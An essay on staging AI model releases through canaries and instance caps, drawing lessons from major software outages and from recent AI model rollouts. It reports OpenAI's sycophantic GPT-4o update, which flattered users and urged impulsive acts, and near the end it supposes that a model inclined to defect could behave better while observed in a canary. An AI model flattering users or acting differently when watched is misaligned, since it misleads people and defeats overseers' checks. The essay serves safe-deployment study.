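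Sessions are much easier to accumulate than days. A stage of 500 instances with half-hour sessions runs 24,000 sessions a day, so it reaches 30,000 in a day and a quarter. After that, widening the stage from 500 to 5,000 instances does little to improve the chance of finding a rare shared trigger, but it makes the loss ten times larger if the trigger arrives. A developer worried about such triggers should therefore start a small stage early and keep it running for a long time.

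The small group still needs enough variety to expose the fault. If the trigger makes each instance fail with probability one half, ten instances are enough, because the chance that all ten survive is about 1 in 1,000. But ten instances answering travel questions won't expose a fault whose trigger affects only instances that handle payroll.

Engineers can test some triggers before they occur, for example by setting the clock in a test to 29 February or feeding the model a false news report. Running a thousand instances does help here, because each can try a different situation, but somebody has to think of those situations first. Google makes a similar point that artificial traffic exercises much of a program's code but leaves out events that nobody included in the traffic.

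Another option, which Google calls traffic teeing, is to send a copy of real requests to the new version and discard its replies. A developer could run a small group of instances this way for months before release, testing the model on each day's actual events without its replies harming customers. This works less well for agents, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones, and a discarded action has no results. Google also warns that the copied requests can interfere with the real service when both use the same data.

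### Widening or rolling back

At the end of a stage, a person or program has to decide what to do next. LinkedIn's software keeps testing as data arrive and can recommend expanding the rollout, stopping it or waiting another day. Xu and colleagues accept up to a 20% chance of expanding the rollout of a feature that exceeds the tolerable risk, but only a 1% chance of holding back one that doesn't, because LinkedIn has other ways to spot bad experiments quickly.

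A test of the rules replayed 484 past experiments. After one day at 5% of users, the software would have recommended widening 58% of them, and a full week of data would not have changed any of those recommendations. Across all stages up to 50%, it would have stopped 29%. The rest would have reached 50% in a median of 12 days, about half the time they actually took.

Those results show that the recommendations are stable, but not that they are safe. The replay used only experiments that had spent at least a week at 50%, so it left out features that staff had withdrawn early. Its data also came from that period at 50%, so it could not include a fault that appeared a month later.

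Xu and colleagues also advise teams to prefer 10% of users for one week over 5% for two weeks. In one of their examples, a feature cuts revenue by 1%, which is too little to detect at 10% of users even in two weeks. Two weeks at 10% loses as much revenue as 1.4 days at full scale, while two days at 50% loses as much as one day at full scale and gives a clear answer. The advice is right for a steady effect like this one, which is present in every session, because more users give more evidence. It is wrong for a trigger that reaches all copies on one day in 100, because it doubles the number of instances at risk and halves the observation time.

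When the evidence is unclear, some rollouts continue by default. LinkedIn's software recommends widening a rollout if the results are still inconclusive after seven days, and an AWS deployment continues unless an alarm goes off. For a cap that protects against shared failures, it seems better to keep the limit where it is until somebody has a positive reason to raise it.

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* contains a stricter default, the error budget. A service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time is allowed about 4.3 minutes of downtime a month. Once it has used that up, the team freezes all changes except urgent fixes until the service has regained some of its budget or the month ends. An update that fails 20% of requests for an hour is equivalent to 12 minutes of downtime if everyone has it, but 36 seconds in a 5% canary.

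People can overrule a gate, so a later stage gives another chance to stop a bad update. Gandalf blocked one Azure update in the canary stage, but the team responsible believed from past experience that its work hadn't caused the faults, and the release manager let the update continue. When Gandalf blocked it again in the pilot, the team investigated properly and found that the update was to blame. A fix was in place by the time customers in the pilot regions complained.

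A *rollback* returns traffic to the earlier version. On AWS, a single alarm during a bake period can trigger one, and the customer chooses whether to move the traffic back in batches or all at once. A rollback is faster if the old version still has machines to run on. Google describes keeping a full set of machines for each version, which lets engineers switch back immediately but requires twice the equipment. AWS's rolling method shuts down old machines after each step, which saves scarce AI processors but leaves fewer machines to return to late in the rollout. A low cap on the new model avoids much of this problem. If 5,000 of 100,000 instances run the new model, the old model is still handling 95% of the work and needs only about 5% more capacity to take over the rest.

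The loss during a stage is then

instances × harm per instance-hour × hours to detect and reverse.

Let a faulty instance do $40 of damage an hour, close to the earlier $1,000 for a day-long task. Gandalf's faster analysis takes about five minutes to reach a decision. If the rollback takes another ten, a fault in 5,000 instances costs

5,000 × $40 × 0.25 = $50,000.

If the fault takes 24 hours to appear, the loss is $4.85 million. Halving the detection time saves about as much as halving the number of instances, provided that the rollback is quick. The formula can also set the size of a stage. A company that can afford to lose $1 million, and expects to need 25 hours to find and reverse a fault, can run up to 1,000 instances.

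A stage's instance-hours should include the time that agents take to stop. If engineers roll back by sending only new sessions to the old model, an agent halfway through an eight-hour job runs for four more hours unless somebody shuts it down. A rollback also cannot recall an email or return a payment, so the harm per instance-hour has to include damage that continues after the instance stops.

### Faults that read like good answers

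Crashes, error codes and response times make up most of the evidence in an ordinary canary, but they can all look normal while a language model gives bad advice to thousands of people. If the model invents a tax rule, it still returns a well-written paragraph on time, and the server records a success. The customer may not notice the mistake until the tax office contacts them. If that takes two weeks, the loss in the example above rises from $50,000 to about $67 million.

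Finding such faults requires reading the answers, and people can read only a sample. If reviewers check one session in 100, the model must run about 3 million sessions before they have a 95% chance of reading an example of a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000. Another model could read every session, but it may make the same error.

New wrong answers are also mixed in with errors that the old model already made. The figure of 30,000 sessions applies when a single failure proves the fault, as when an agent deletes a database. If the old model gives a bad answer 1% of the time and the new one 1.01%, engineers must compare two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate, they need about 16 million graded sessions from each version. If the new model doubled the error rate to 2%, they would need only about 2,300 from each.

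Errors concentrated in difficult requests are easier to find if engineers look at those requests separately, which is the main argument of the tianpan.co blog post *Your AI Feature Ramp Is Rolling Out on the Wrong Axis*. A percentage rollout picks users at random, so every stage contains the same small proportion of difficult requests, and the average hides their failures. The post goes too far in claiming that teams therefore learn nothing from widening the rollout, since a larger stage still contains more difficult requests to examine.

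For example, suppose 5% of requests are difficult, and a new model fails on 20% of them where the old one failed on 10%. Both fail on 1% of the rest. The overall error rate rises only from 1.45% to 1.95%, which takes about 10,500 sessions from each version to detect. If engineers grade only the difficult requests, they need about 200 from each version, which they would find in roughly 4,000 sessions per version.

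The same post proposes limiting how many times an agent may use a tool in one task, then raising that limit from one to three to five. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes seven steps correctly 70% of the time, so longer tasks fail more often, and an agent with more steps can usually do more damage before anyone intervenes. The post recommends giving every user each new limit at the same time. That would expose the whole service to a shared fault on the first day, so a developer who adopts the idea should first raise the limit for a capped number of instances.

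## Software updates that failed everywhere at once

Between 2022 and 2025, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and the Canadian telephone company Rogers each released a change that broke a service for a whole country or for customers around the world. All five companies already released some kinds of changes in stages, with tests in between. The harmful change either bypassed the stages or passed through all of them without raising an alarm. All five failures are documented in detail, mostly by the companies responsible. A developer that limits how many instances of a new AI model run at once could fail in most of the same ways.

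### A second channel with no stages

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies install on their computers to detect and block attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch other programs start and files change. A serious bug in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while one in an ordinary program closes only that program.

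CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out small files of rules describing suspicious behaviour for the program to look for. Attackers change their methods quickly, so it released these files to customers after an automatic check, without stages.

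CrowdStrike introduced the fault in February 2024 with version 7.11, which added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the feature's definition listed 21 fields a rule could examine, but the program's code supplied only 20 values. A rule that looked for a particular value in the 21st field would make the program read past the end of its list into memory it should not access, which crashes Windows when it happens in the kernel.

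Nobody noticed for almost five months because a rule can have a wildcard in a field, which accepts anything, so the program doesn't need to read the value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field. The four sets of rules it released in March and April didn't use that field either, and they all worked. CrowdStrike also puts every new Windows version of the program through Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests use the rule files that exist at the time.

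On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more sets of rules, one of which looked for a particular value in the 21st field. The automatic check passed the file because it used the definition that listed 21 fields. Computers that received the file crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of a message between programs. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it.

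The file could crash any Windows computer that had Falcon version 7.11 or later and was online during the 78 minutes before the file was withdrawn. Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind were safe only if that version was older than 7.11. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online, close to the normal level, which usually varies by about 1% from week to week.

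None of the four earlier releases could have triggered the fault, so more releases like them would have added no evidence that the new file was safe. They may have looked like successful stages of a rollout, and CrowdStrike lists them among its reasons for trusting the file.

A canary would almost certainly have caught this bug, which appeared soon after the file arrived and seems to have affected every computer that loaded it. A hundred test machines and a few minutes would probably have been enough. CrowdStrike now sends rule files to a canary and then to progressively wider groups, with a bake time after each step, and customers can choose when and where they receive the files. It also corrected the number of values, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and wrote tests that put a specific value in every field.

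### Staged software and instant settings

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers websites' pages to visitors and blocks attacks. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), new software goes first to its employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with non-paying customers, and the system automatically reverts a release if a metric goes wrong. Changes to settings, however, reached 90% of servers within seconds, which caused two large outages less than three weeks apart.

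The first, on 18 November 2025, began when engineers changed a database's access permissions, according to Cloudflare (2025). After the change, a query began to return duplicates. The query built a file listing the features, or traits of a request, that Cloudflare's machine-learning model uses to estimate how likely the request is to come from a bot. The file went to every server every five minutes. It normally held about 60 features, and the software on the servers had room for 200. The duplicates took it past 200, and the software failed instead of ignoring the extra lines.

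Web pages began to fail at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. *Code Orange* puts the failure at about two hours and ten minutes, an hour less than the time from 11:20 to 14:30. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

Engineers updated the database one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part. If a tenth of the database had been updated, roughly one file in ten would have been bad, but each bad file went to every server. Staging the database change therefore affected how often the whole network failed, but it didn't reduce the number of customers exposed to each failure.

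The fault was also harder to find because the network kept failing and recovering as bad files alternated with good ones. Internal errors rarely behave this way, so engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, which strengthened the suspicion. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers did not focus on restoring an old copy of the file until 13:37.

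The second outage, on 5 December, followed a staged change. Cloudflare was gradually raising the amount of each request that its firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off, using the system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

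Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers then used a kill switch for misbehaving rules, following the standard procedure. But nobody had ever used it on a rule of this type, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the older version of Cloudflare's software for many years. Websites that used both that version and a common set of firewall rules returned errors for about 25 minutes. These sites accounted for 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handled.

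The December outage suggests that the size or purpose of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs a canary, even when the change only turns off an unused tool. An AI developer that plans to stop every instance of a misbehaving model with a single command should test that command on a few instances beforehand, including some in the middle of long tasks.

After the November outage, Cloudflare began to slow down the release of its settings changes, but it had not finished this work when the December outage happened. In 2026 it reported that the work was complete. A new system, Snapstone, packages a change to settings or data, releases it in steps while monitoring the effects, and reverts it if something goes wrong. If a server cannot read a new file, it now keeps using the old one. If there is no usable old file, the server generally lets traffic through without the missing feature when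 that is better than blocking the traffic.

Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Free customers get each change first, and the most important customers get changes last and more slowly. The company deployed changes to one such service more than 50 times in one week, so staged releases can still be frequent.

Cloudflare also built backup routes into 18 important services. It protects its own tools with its own products, so when those products failed, engineers lost access to some of the tools they needed for repairs. The company held a drill with more than 200 people in April 2026.

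Cloudflare says that this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible because it designed the work around them, but it is weaker evidence that the work would prevent the next one, which may have a different cause. Cloudflare also says that internal settings changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases", so some presumably still do. The obvious reason to allow exceptions is to respond quickly to attackers, but the December outage began during that kind of work.

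Changes to the instructions that all instances of an AI service share also spread quickly. If a company runs 5,000 instances of a new model and 95,000 of the old one on the same instructions, a mistake in them affects all 100,000, regardless of the cap on the new model. The company therefore has to stage changes to instructions, tools and shared documents as well.

### A release that never ran the faulty code

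Google's failure on 12 June 2025 involved a setting that spread instantly, but here the faulty code had gone through a careful rollout two weeks earlier. Ventrata, whose checkout pages failed that day, reproduces Google's incident report in its status notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies. Its Service Control program checks whether each request to those services is authorized and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy, which reads policies from a regional database. On 29 May Google added a quota check to the program and released the new version region by region.

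The new check ran only when a particular kind of policy was present. There were none during the rollout, so no region ran the new code. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, somebody added a policy that contained blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's system copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region at once, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

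Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. Google had built a switch to turn off the new check in an emergency. It was ready to use after about 25 minutes, and the engineers had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes, whereas the policy had reached every region in seconds.

Recovery in some large regions took longer because the restarting copies of Service Control all contacted the database at once and overloaded it. Programs usually avoid this by waiting a random and increasing time before each retry, but Service Control did not. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in Google's us-central1 region. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists the whole incident at 7 hours and 27 minutes. BTW Media's *One policy every region* adds that machines and data streams that were already running mostly kept working,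 but customers had trouble inspecting, changing or repairing them.

Google says a feature flag, a setting that turns on new code for chosen customers, would have let it catch the bug in staging. It normally turns a flag on for its own internal projects first. Google's claim seems true only if somebody had added a policy that triggered the bug while the flag was on for only a few projects. If Google had turned the flag on everywhere before the first such policy appeared, the result would have been the same. Google also promised to spread policy data gradually, with time to check it, even where the business wants it everywhere at once, and this repair looks more important. Its other promises were to let requests through if one of the checks failed and to make programs spread out their attempts to reconnect.

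A model under a cap can have untested abilities in the same way. For example, a developer might give an agent a bank transfer tool, but none of the first 500 customers connects a bank account. After a month, the developer has many thousands of sessions without problems but no evidence about transfers. If it then connects accounts for everyone by default, the tool gets its first use across the whole service at once. To avoid this, the developer can count how often agents use each tool and set a separate, lower cap for instances with a tool they have rarely used.

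### A crash after the last health check

Google's rollout finished before the trigger appeared, so its stages could not expose the fault. The trigger was present in every stage of Microsoft's rollout, but the crash came too late for the checks between stages to catch it.

Azure Front Door carries traffic to Microsoft's customers' websites and applications through more than 200 locations worldwide. In *Azure Front Door*, a post about two outages in October 2025, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe how quickly different changes move through the system. New software takes two to three weeks to roll out. Security data, such as lists of malicious addresses, goes out daily with more than 12 hours of bake time, when engineers watch for problems before continuing. Customers' changes to their own settings reached every location in 5 to 10 minutes, which was normal for the industry.

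Even these quick changes went through a pre-canary stage and a canary stage, then spread in increasingly large waves. Before each step, the system checked that errors and delays were within strict limits and rechecked the earlier stages. After a change had gone everywhere, the system saved the settings as the "last known good" version for automatic rollback.

Two days before the outage of 9 October, a defect turned one customer's change into data that Front Door's servers could not process, and the gate blocked it. When engineers then tried to clean up the blocked data by hand, they bypassed the gate, and the data spread beyond the canary sites. The outage mainly affected Europe, where availability fell by about 6%, and Africa, where it fell by about 16%. According to *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's review, the cleanup began at 07:30 UTC, customers noticed 20 minutes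 later, and the incident ended at 16:00. Microsoft has since changed its tools so that maintenance work must go through the same stages as any other change.

On 29 October nobody bypassed the rollout gates. A series of customer changes, handled by two different versions of Microsoft's software, again produced data that the servers could not process safely. The gates missed the problem because each server reported success to the rollout system once it had loaded the new settings and begun using them for new requests. Requests already in progress continued with the old settings, which the server deleted in the background after those requests finished. A bug in the count of what was still in use made the server crash during this cleanup.

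Each stage therefore passed its health checks. By the time the servers began to crash, the bad settings were everywhere. The system had also saved them as the last known good copy, so a rollback to that copy would have reinstalled them.

The outage affected every application that used Front Door. It lasted from 15:41 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice from Cambrionix, an affected company. Most of the delay came from restarting the servers. A later post, *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), explains that another defect discarded the prepared settings that each server kept for emergencies. The servers then had to rebuild the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers, which took about 4.5 hours, compared with about one hour from the stored copies.

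Microsoft blocked customers from changing their settings until 5 November while it installed the first safeguards. Servers now finish processing new settings before they report success, so a fault like this one should appear within ten seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the wait after each one, which slowed a worldwide change to about 45 minutes. By March 2026, with other safeguards in place, it had cut this to about 20 minutes. Operators can now return to any earlier saved version, so they can still recover if one saved version is faulty.

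One safeguard is a small, separate canary process on every server, which Microsoft calls the Food Taster. It loads each new group of settings before the processes that handle customers' traffic do. It serves no customers itself, so they should notice nothing if it crashes. In a January 2026 drill, engineers deliberately gave it faulty settings. It crashed as intended, and the update stopped within about five seconds.

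Microsoft also moved some of its own critical services to a separate set of servers that ran on settings a day old. The delay protects them from any fault that shows up elsewhere within a day, even if no gate catches it. An AI developer could similarly keep some customers, such as hospitals, on a version that others had already used for some months.

The October outage gives developers a reason to judge each stage of a new model's rollout by the full consequences of finished tasks. For example, an agent might reorganise a company's files and report success, but break the accounts department's end-of-month report. If the developer counts that session as a success the same day and widens the release, it repeats Microsoft's mistake over a longer period. The developer should also keep the old model, with its instructions and tools, for longer than the slowest expected fault would take to appear,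 because a new model that has passed every stage is not yet a safe fallback.

### Five successes and a lower risk rating

Microsoft's gates gave the wrong answer about a change. At Rogers, earlier successes made the gate for a later change weaker.

On 8 July 2022 Rogers lost its mobile, home telephone and internet services across Canada. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (Xona Partners, 2024), an independent study for the Canadian telecoms regulator, reports that the outage lasted from 4:58 a.m. until 7:00 a.m. the next day and affected more than 12 million customers. Many could not reach the emergency number 9-1-1, and an electronic payment service stopped working.

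Rogers was upgrading its core network, which carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic, in seven phases. The first five had gone well. In the sixth, staff deleted a filter from the routers that feed the core network, to tidy up their settings. The filter had prevented those routers from passing on an enormous list of internet routes. Without it, they sent more routes than the core routers could hold in memory. The core routers had no limit on the number of routes they would accept, and they crashed within 15 minutes.

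Rogers had rated the first change in the series "High" risk and later ones "Medium". An algorithm that took account of earlier successes rated the change that caused the outage "Low", so staff did not have to test it in a laboratory, seek approval from higher up, or give it any additional scrutiny. Xona Partners judged that normal industry practice would have been to treat any change to this type of filter as high risk.

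Each phase made a different change, so success with the first five was little evidence about deleting a filter. The algorithm would have made some sense if each phase had repeated the same action, but even then five successes would have been weak evidence, because a process that fails 45% of the time still succeeds five times in a row about one time in twenty.

A developer that raises the cap on a model from 500 to 5,000 to 50,000 instances could easily repeat Rogers' mistake, because each increase may look like the same action. In practice, a larger stage often includes new kinds of customers, longer tasks or additional tools, and the worst possible loss grows tenfold each time. If the developer lightens its review at each step because the last one went well, the largest stage will get the weakest review.

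Xona Partners found that Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause. The network that engineers used to reach faulty equipment ran over the core network that had failed, so Rogers had to send people to the sites. Most staff used Rogers phones and could not call each other, so after nearly five hours the company began distributing SIM cards from its competitors. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and its engineers at first tried to undo the wrong one.

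Rogers's repairs included a limit on routes, a separate network for managing equipment, backup connections from other companies, and more laboratory testing. Rogers also decided to split its core network so that one fault could not stop both mobile and fixed-line services, but it had not finished this when Xona Partners reported. Rogers's new risk algorithm would have rated the change that caused the outage as high risk. Xona Partners approved of the algorithm but cautioned that it was complex and that only use would show whether it worked.

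Several of these companies lost tools they needed during the failure. Cloudflare's engineers had trouble getting into their own systems, Google couldn't post on its status page for about an hour, and Rogers' staff had no phones. An AI developer can have the same problem if its engineers use the new model to monitor the service, search the logs and write the fix. Those instances would share the fault they were being used to find, so a developer should keep some of this work on an older model or make sure people can do it unaided.

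### How far the comparison goes

| Event | What was staged | What was not | Why the gate missed it | Lesson for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | New versions of the program | Files of detection rules | The automatic check allowed for 21 values and the program had 20; earlier files never used the 21st | Stage changes to instructions and tools as well as to weights |
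| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Software, and the change to the database | The file built from the database | The file went straight to every server | Stage shared data at the point where instances receive it |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Software, and the larger firewall limit | Turning off a test tool | The command skipped the stages | Try the stop command on a few instances first |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Code, region by region | The policy that made the code run | The new code never ran during the rollout | Count uses of each tool, as well as sessions |
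| Azure Front Door, 9 October 2025 | Customers' settings | A manual cleanup | It blocked the data, then engineers went around it | Apply the cap to maintenance and emergency work |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Customers' settings | Deletion of the old settings, which came after each health check | Servers reported success before they crashed | Wait for the consequences of tasks, and keep several old versions |
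| Rogers, 8 July 2022 | A network upgrade, in seven phases | Testing of the sixth phase | Earlier successes had lowered the risk rating | Do not relax the tests as the cap rises |

These cases make staging look more effective than it would be for AI models, because bad advice from a language model does not cause crashes or error messages. Computers crashed, web pages returned errors and phones stopped working, so the companies knew within minutes that something was wrong, even if they did not know why. A small first stage that ran the faulty code for a few minutes would have exposed most of these faults.

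The software faults were also more uniform than those of language models may be. CrowdStrike's bug crashed every computer under the same conditions, but a shared weakness in a language model may affect only some of the sessions that encounter its trigger. That would reduce the worst-case damage but make the fault harder to find with a small canary release.

Engineers can usually correct a software bug once they find it. CrowdStrike traced its fault to a particular field and corrected the code within weeks. A fault in an AI model's billions of weights usually can't be fixed by changing a single line. The developer can withdraw the model, filter its output or train it further, which may introduce new faults. A working older version is therefore even more valuable to an AI developer than it was to Microsoft.

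One fix that Cloudflare and Google adopted would not suit some AI agents. Both companies decided that if certain checks break, their systems should let requests through, because a website without bot detection is better than no website. But if the payment check breaks on an agent that moves money, letting payments through could cost far more than an hour's delay, so developers should make tools like this stop instead.

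The sample is also biased. These failures are well known because they were enormous, whereas a bad update that a canary stops rarely gets a public report. Microsoft's figures for Gandalf, its system for stopping bad Azure updates, are an exception. The seven outages in the table show ways staging can fail, but not how often it does. The companies also wrote most of the accounts themselves, and the public version of the Rogers study leaves out many technical details.

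The largest difference is that none of these programs could have deliberately behaved better during a canary release. A model inclined to defect might do that, so a developer could follow every lesson in the table and still widen its release.

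## How AI developers have staged new models

AI developers have released models in steps since at least 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Today most large developers host their models themselves, so they can decide who gets a new version and when. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both try changes on a small group of users first, as ordinary software companies do. In 2025 each published a detailed account of faults that were not caught in those trials.

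### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, went along with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes to the model's training, including one that rewarded the kinds of answers users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

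The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks, and its results on sets of test questions looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people on the old one. The users given the update seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' reactions. It went with the users' reactions and released the update.

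The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because people like flattery. Training had rewarded responses that got a thumbs-up, and the test then judged the model partly by its thumbs-up ratings. A test ten times as large would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. The earlier estimate that 30,000 sessions are enough to catch a 1 in 10,000 fault assumes that someone who sees the fault will recognise it.

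OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. After two days of monitoring, it was clear by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. All GPT-4o users in ChatGPT therefore had the faulty version for more than two days before OpenAI changed anything, and removing it completely took about four days.

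If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users over that weekend, a twentieth as many people would have been exposed. It is less clear that OpenAI would have noticed the problem, because user feedback was among the signals that changed its mind, and a twentieth of the users would have sent roughly a twentieth of the complaints. The small A/B test had already suggested that users liked the update.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the A/B results are good and the only evidence is human judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an extra trial with volunteers who want to give feedback. OpenAI had expected the April change to be subtle and hadn't announced it. Like Rogers, it had treated a change as minor because of the effect it expected.

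### Three faults in Claude's servers

Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025, although Anthropic had not changed the models' weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software that runs them.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Share of requests | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Fix began on 4 September and reached Anthropic's own service by 16 September |
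| Stray characters appeared in replies | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Not published | 2 September |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature that would let the model handle much longer texts. The fault stayed at a low level for 24 days. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among the servers, and the share of misrouted requests grew to 20 times its original level.

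The 0.8% was in effect an accidental canary, smaller than the 1% at which Google usually starts. Engineers got no warning from it because a canary has to be compared with other traffic, and nobody knew this group existed. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persisted. Even then, engineers didn't immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with the routine change made that day.

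The share of requests affected can also make a fault look smaller than it is. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the fault was active had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of this if each message's risk had been independent. But once one message had gone to the wrong server, later ones in the exchange were likely to follow it, so the fault affected some people much more than others.

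Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and release to canary groups. The company says the tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also made those problems harder to investigate, since they limit when engineers may read users' conversations.

The dropped-word fault was hard to detect. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for one type of processor sometimes discarded the most likely next word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a second, deeper fault. Whether that fault appeared depended on what the computer had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same question could succeed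 once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

A cap on a new model would not have covered these faults, because they came from the servers and not from new weights. To be protected, a developer would have to treat a change in the server software as a new version and start again with a small number of instances. Anthropic already had one form of protection, since it runs the same models on three kinds of processor, and the stray characters and dropped words affected only its own service, not the copies of Claude that customers reach through Amazon and Google. Differences in how instances with identical weights are run can therefore keep a fault from reaching all of them, provided the fault isn't in the weights.

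Anthropic took far longer to reverse these faults than the five minutes Gandalf took to reach a decision. The stray characters lasted eight days on Sonnet 4. Anthropic took 12 days to roll out the routing fix on its own service and slightly longer on Amazon's, though the share of misrouted requests there had never exceeded 0.18%.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6: a short list of customers

In 2026 developers began to withhold whole models from general release, mainly because the models had become good at breaking into computers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but was worried enough about the model to give it only to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) lists Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Nvidia among the first partners, along with about 40 other organisations that build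 or maintain critical software. Amazon's cloud service offered the model only in its northern Virginia region and only to approved organisations, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

Eight weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme beyond its roughly 50 original partners to about 150 more, in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new member must meet security requirements before it gets access. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, which was good evidence that the model was useful to defenders but doesn't show how often it misbehaved. Anthropic said it still lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release.

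Anthropic did not try to limit how much each partner used Mythos Preview. It reported with approval that every partner had begun using the model at large scale within the first weeks. It had chosen organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This reverses the order that Cloudflare and Microsoft use, in which the most important customers get a change last. It makes sense for a defensive programme, because those customers need the repairs soonest, but it is a poor order for catching a shared fault. Many partners were using the model to write the repairs as well as to find the flaws, so any subtle mistake it tended to make in the repairs would have gone first into software that hundreds of millions of people rely on.

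Later in June, OpenAI restricted its three GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which was Sol, at the US government's request. It said the preview was for "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government, and that it planned a general release within weeks. It added that it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon.

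The restriction ended on 9 July, when OpenAI began a public rollout after the Trump administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). Federal agencies had been evaluating the model during the preview. Release therefore depended on the government's judgement of what the model could do, and the preview mostly gave the agencies time to decide. The twenty organisations in the preview could still have provided useful evidence about faults, especially if they used the model heavily, but they were probably too few to represent the range of public use.

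### Fable 5: a model withdrawn from everyone

Anthropic released two versions of a single model on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and made Claude Fable 5 available to the public. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that seem to involve a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The public release therefore limited what people could do with Fable 5, but it had no small first stage.

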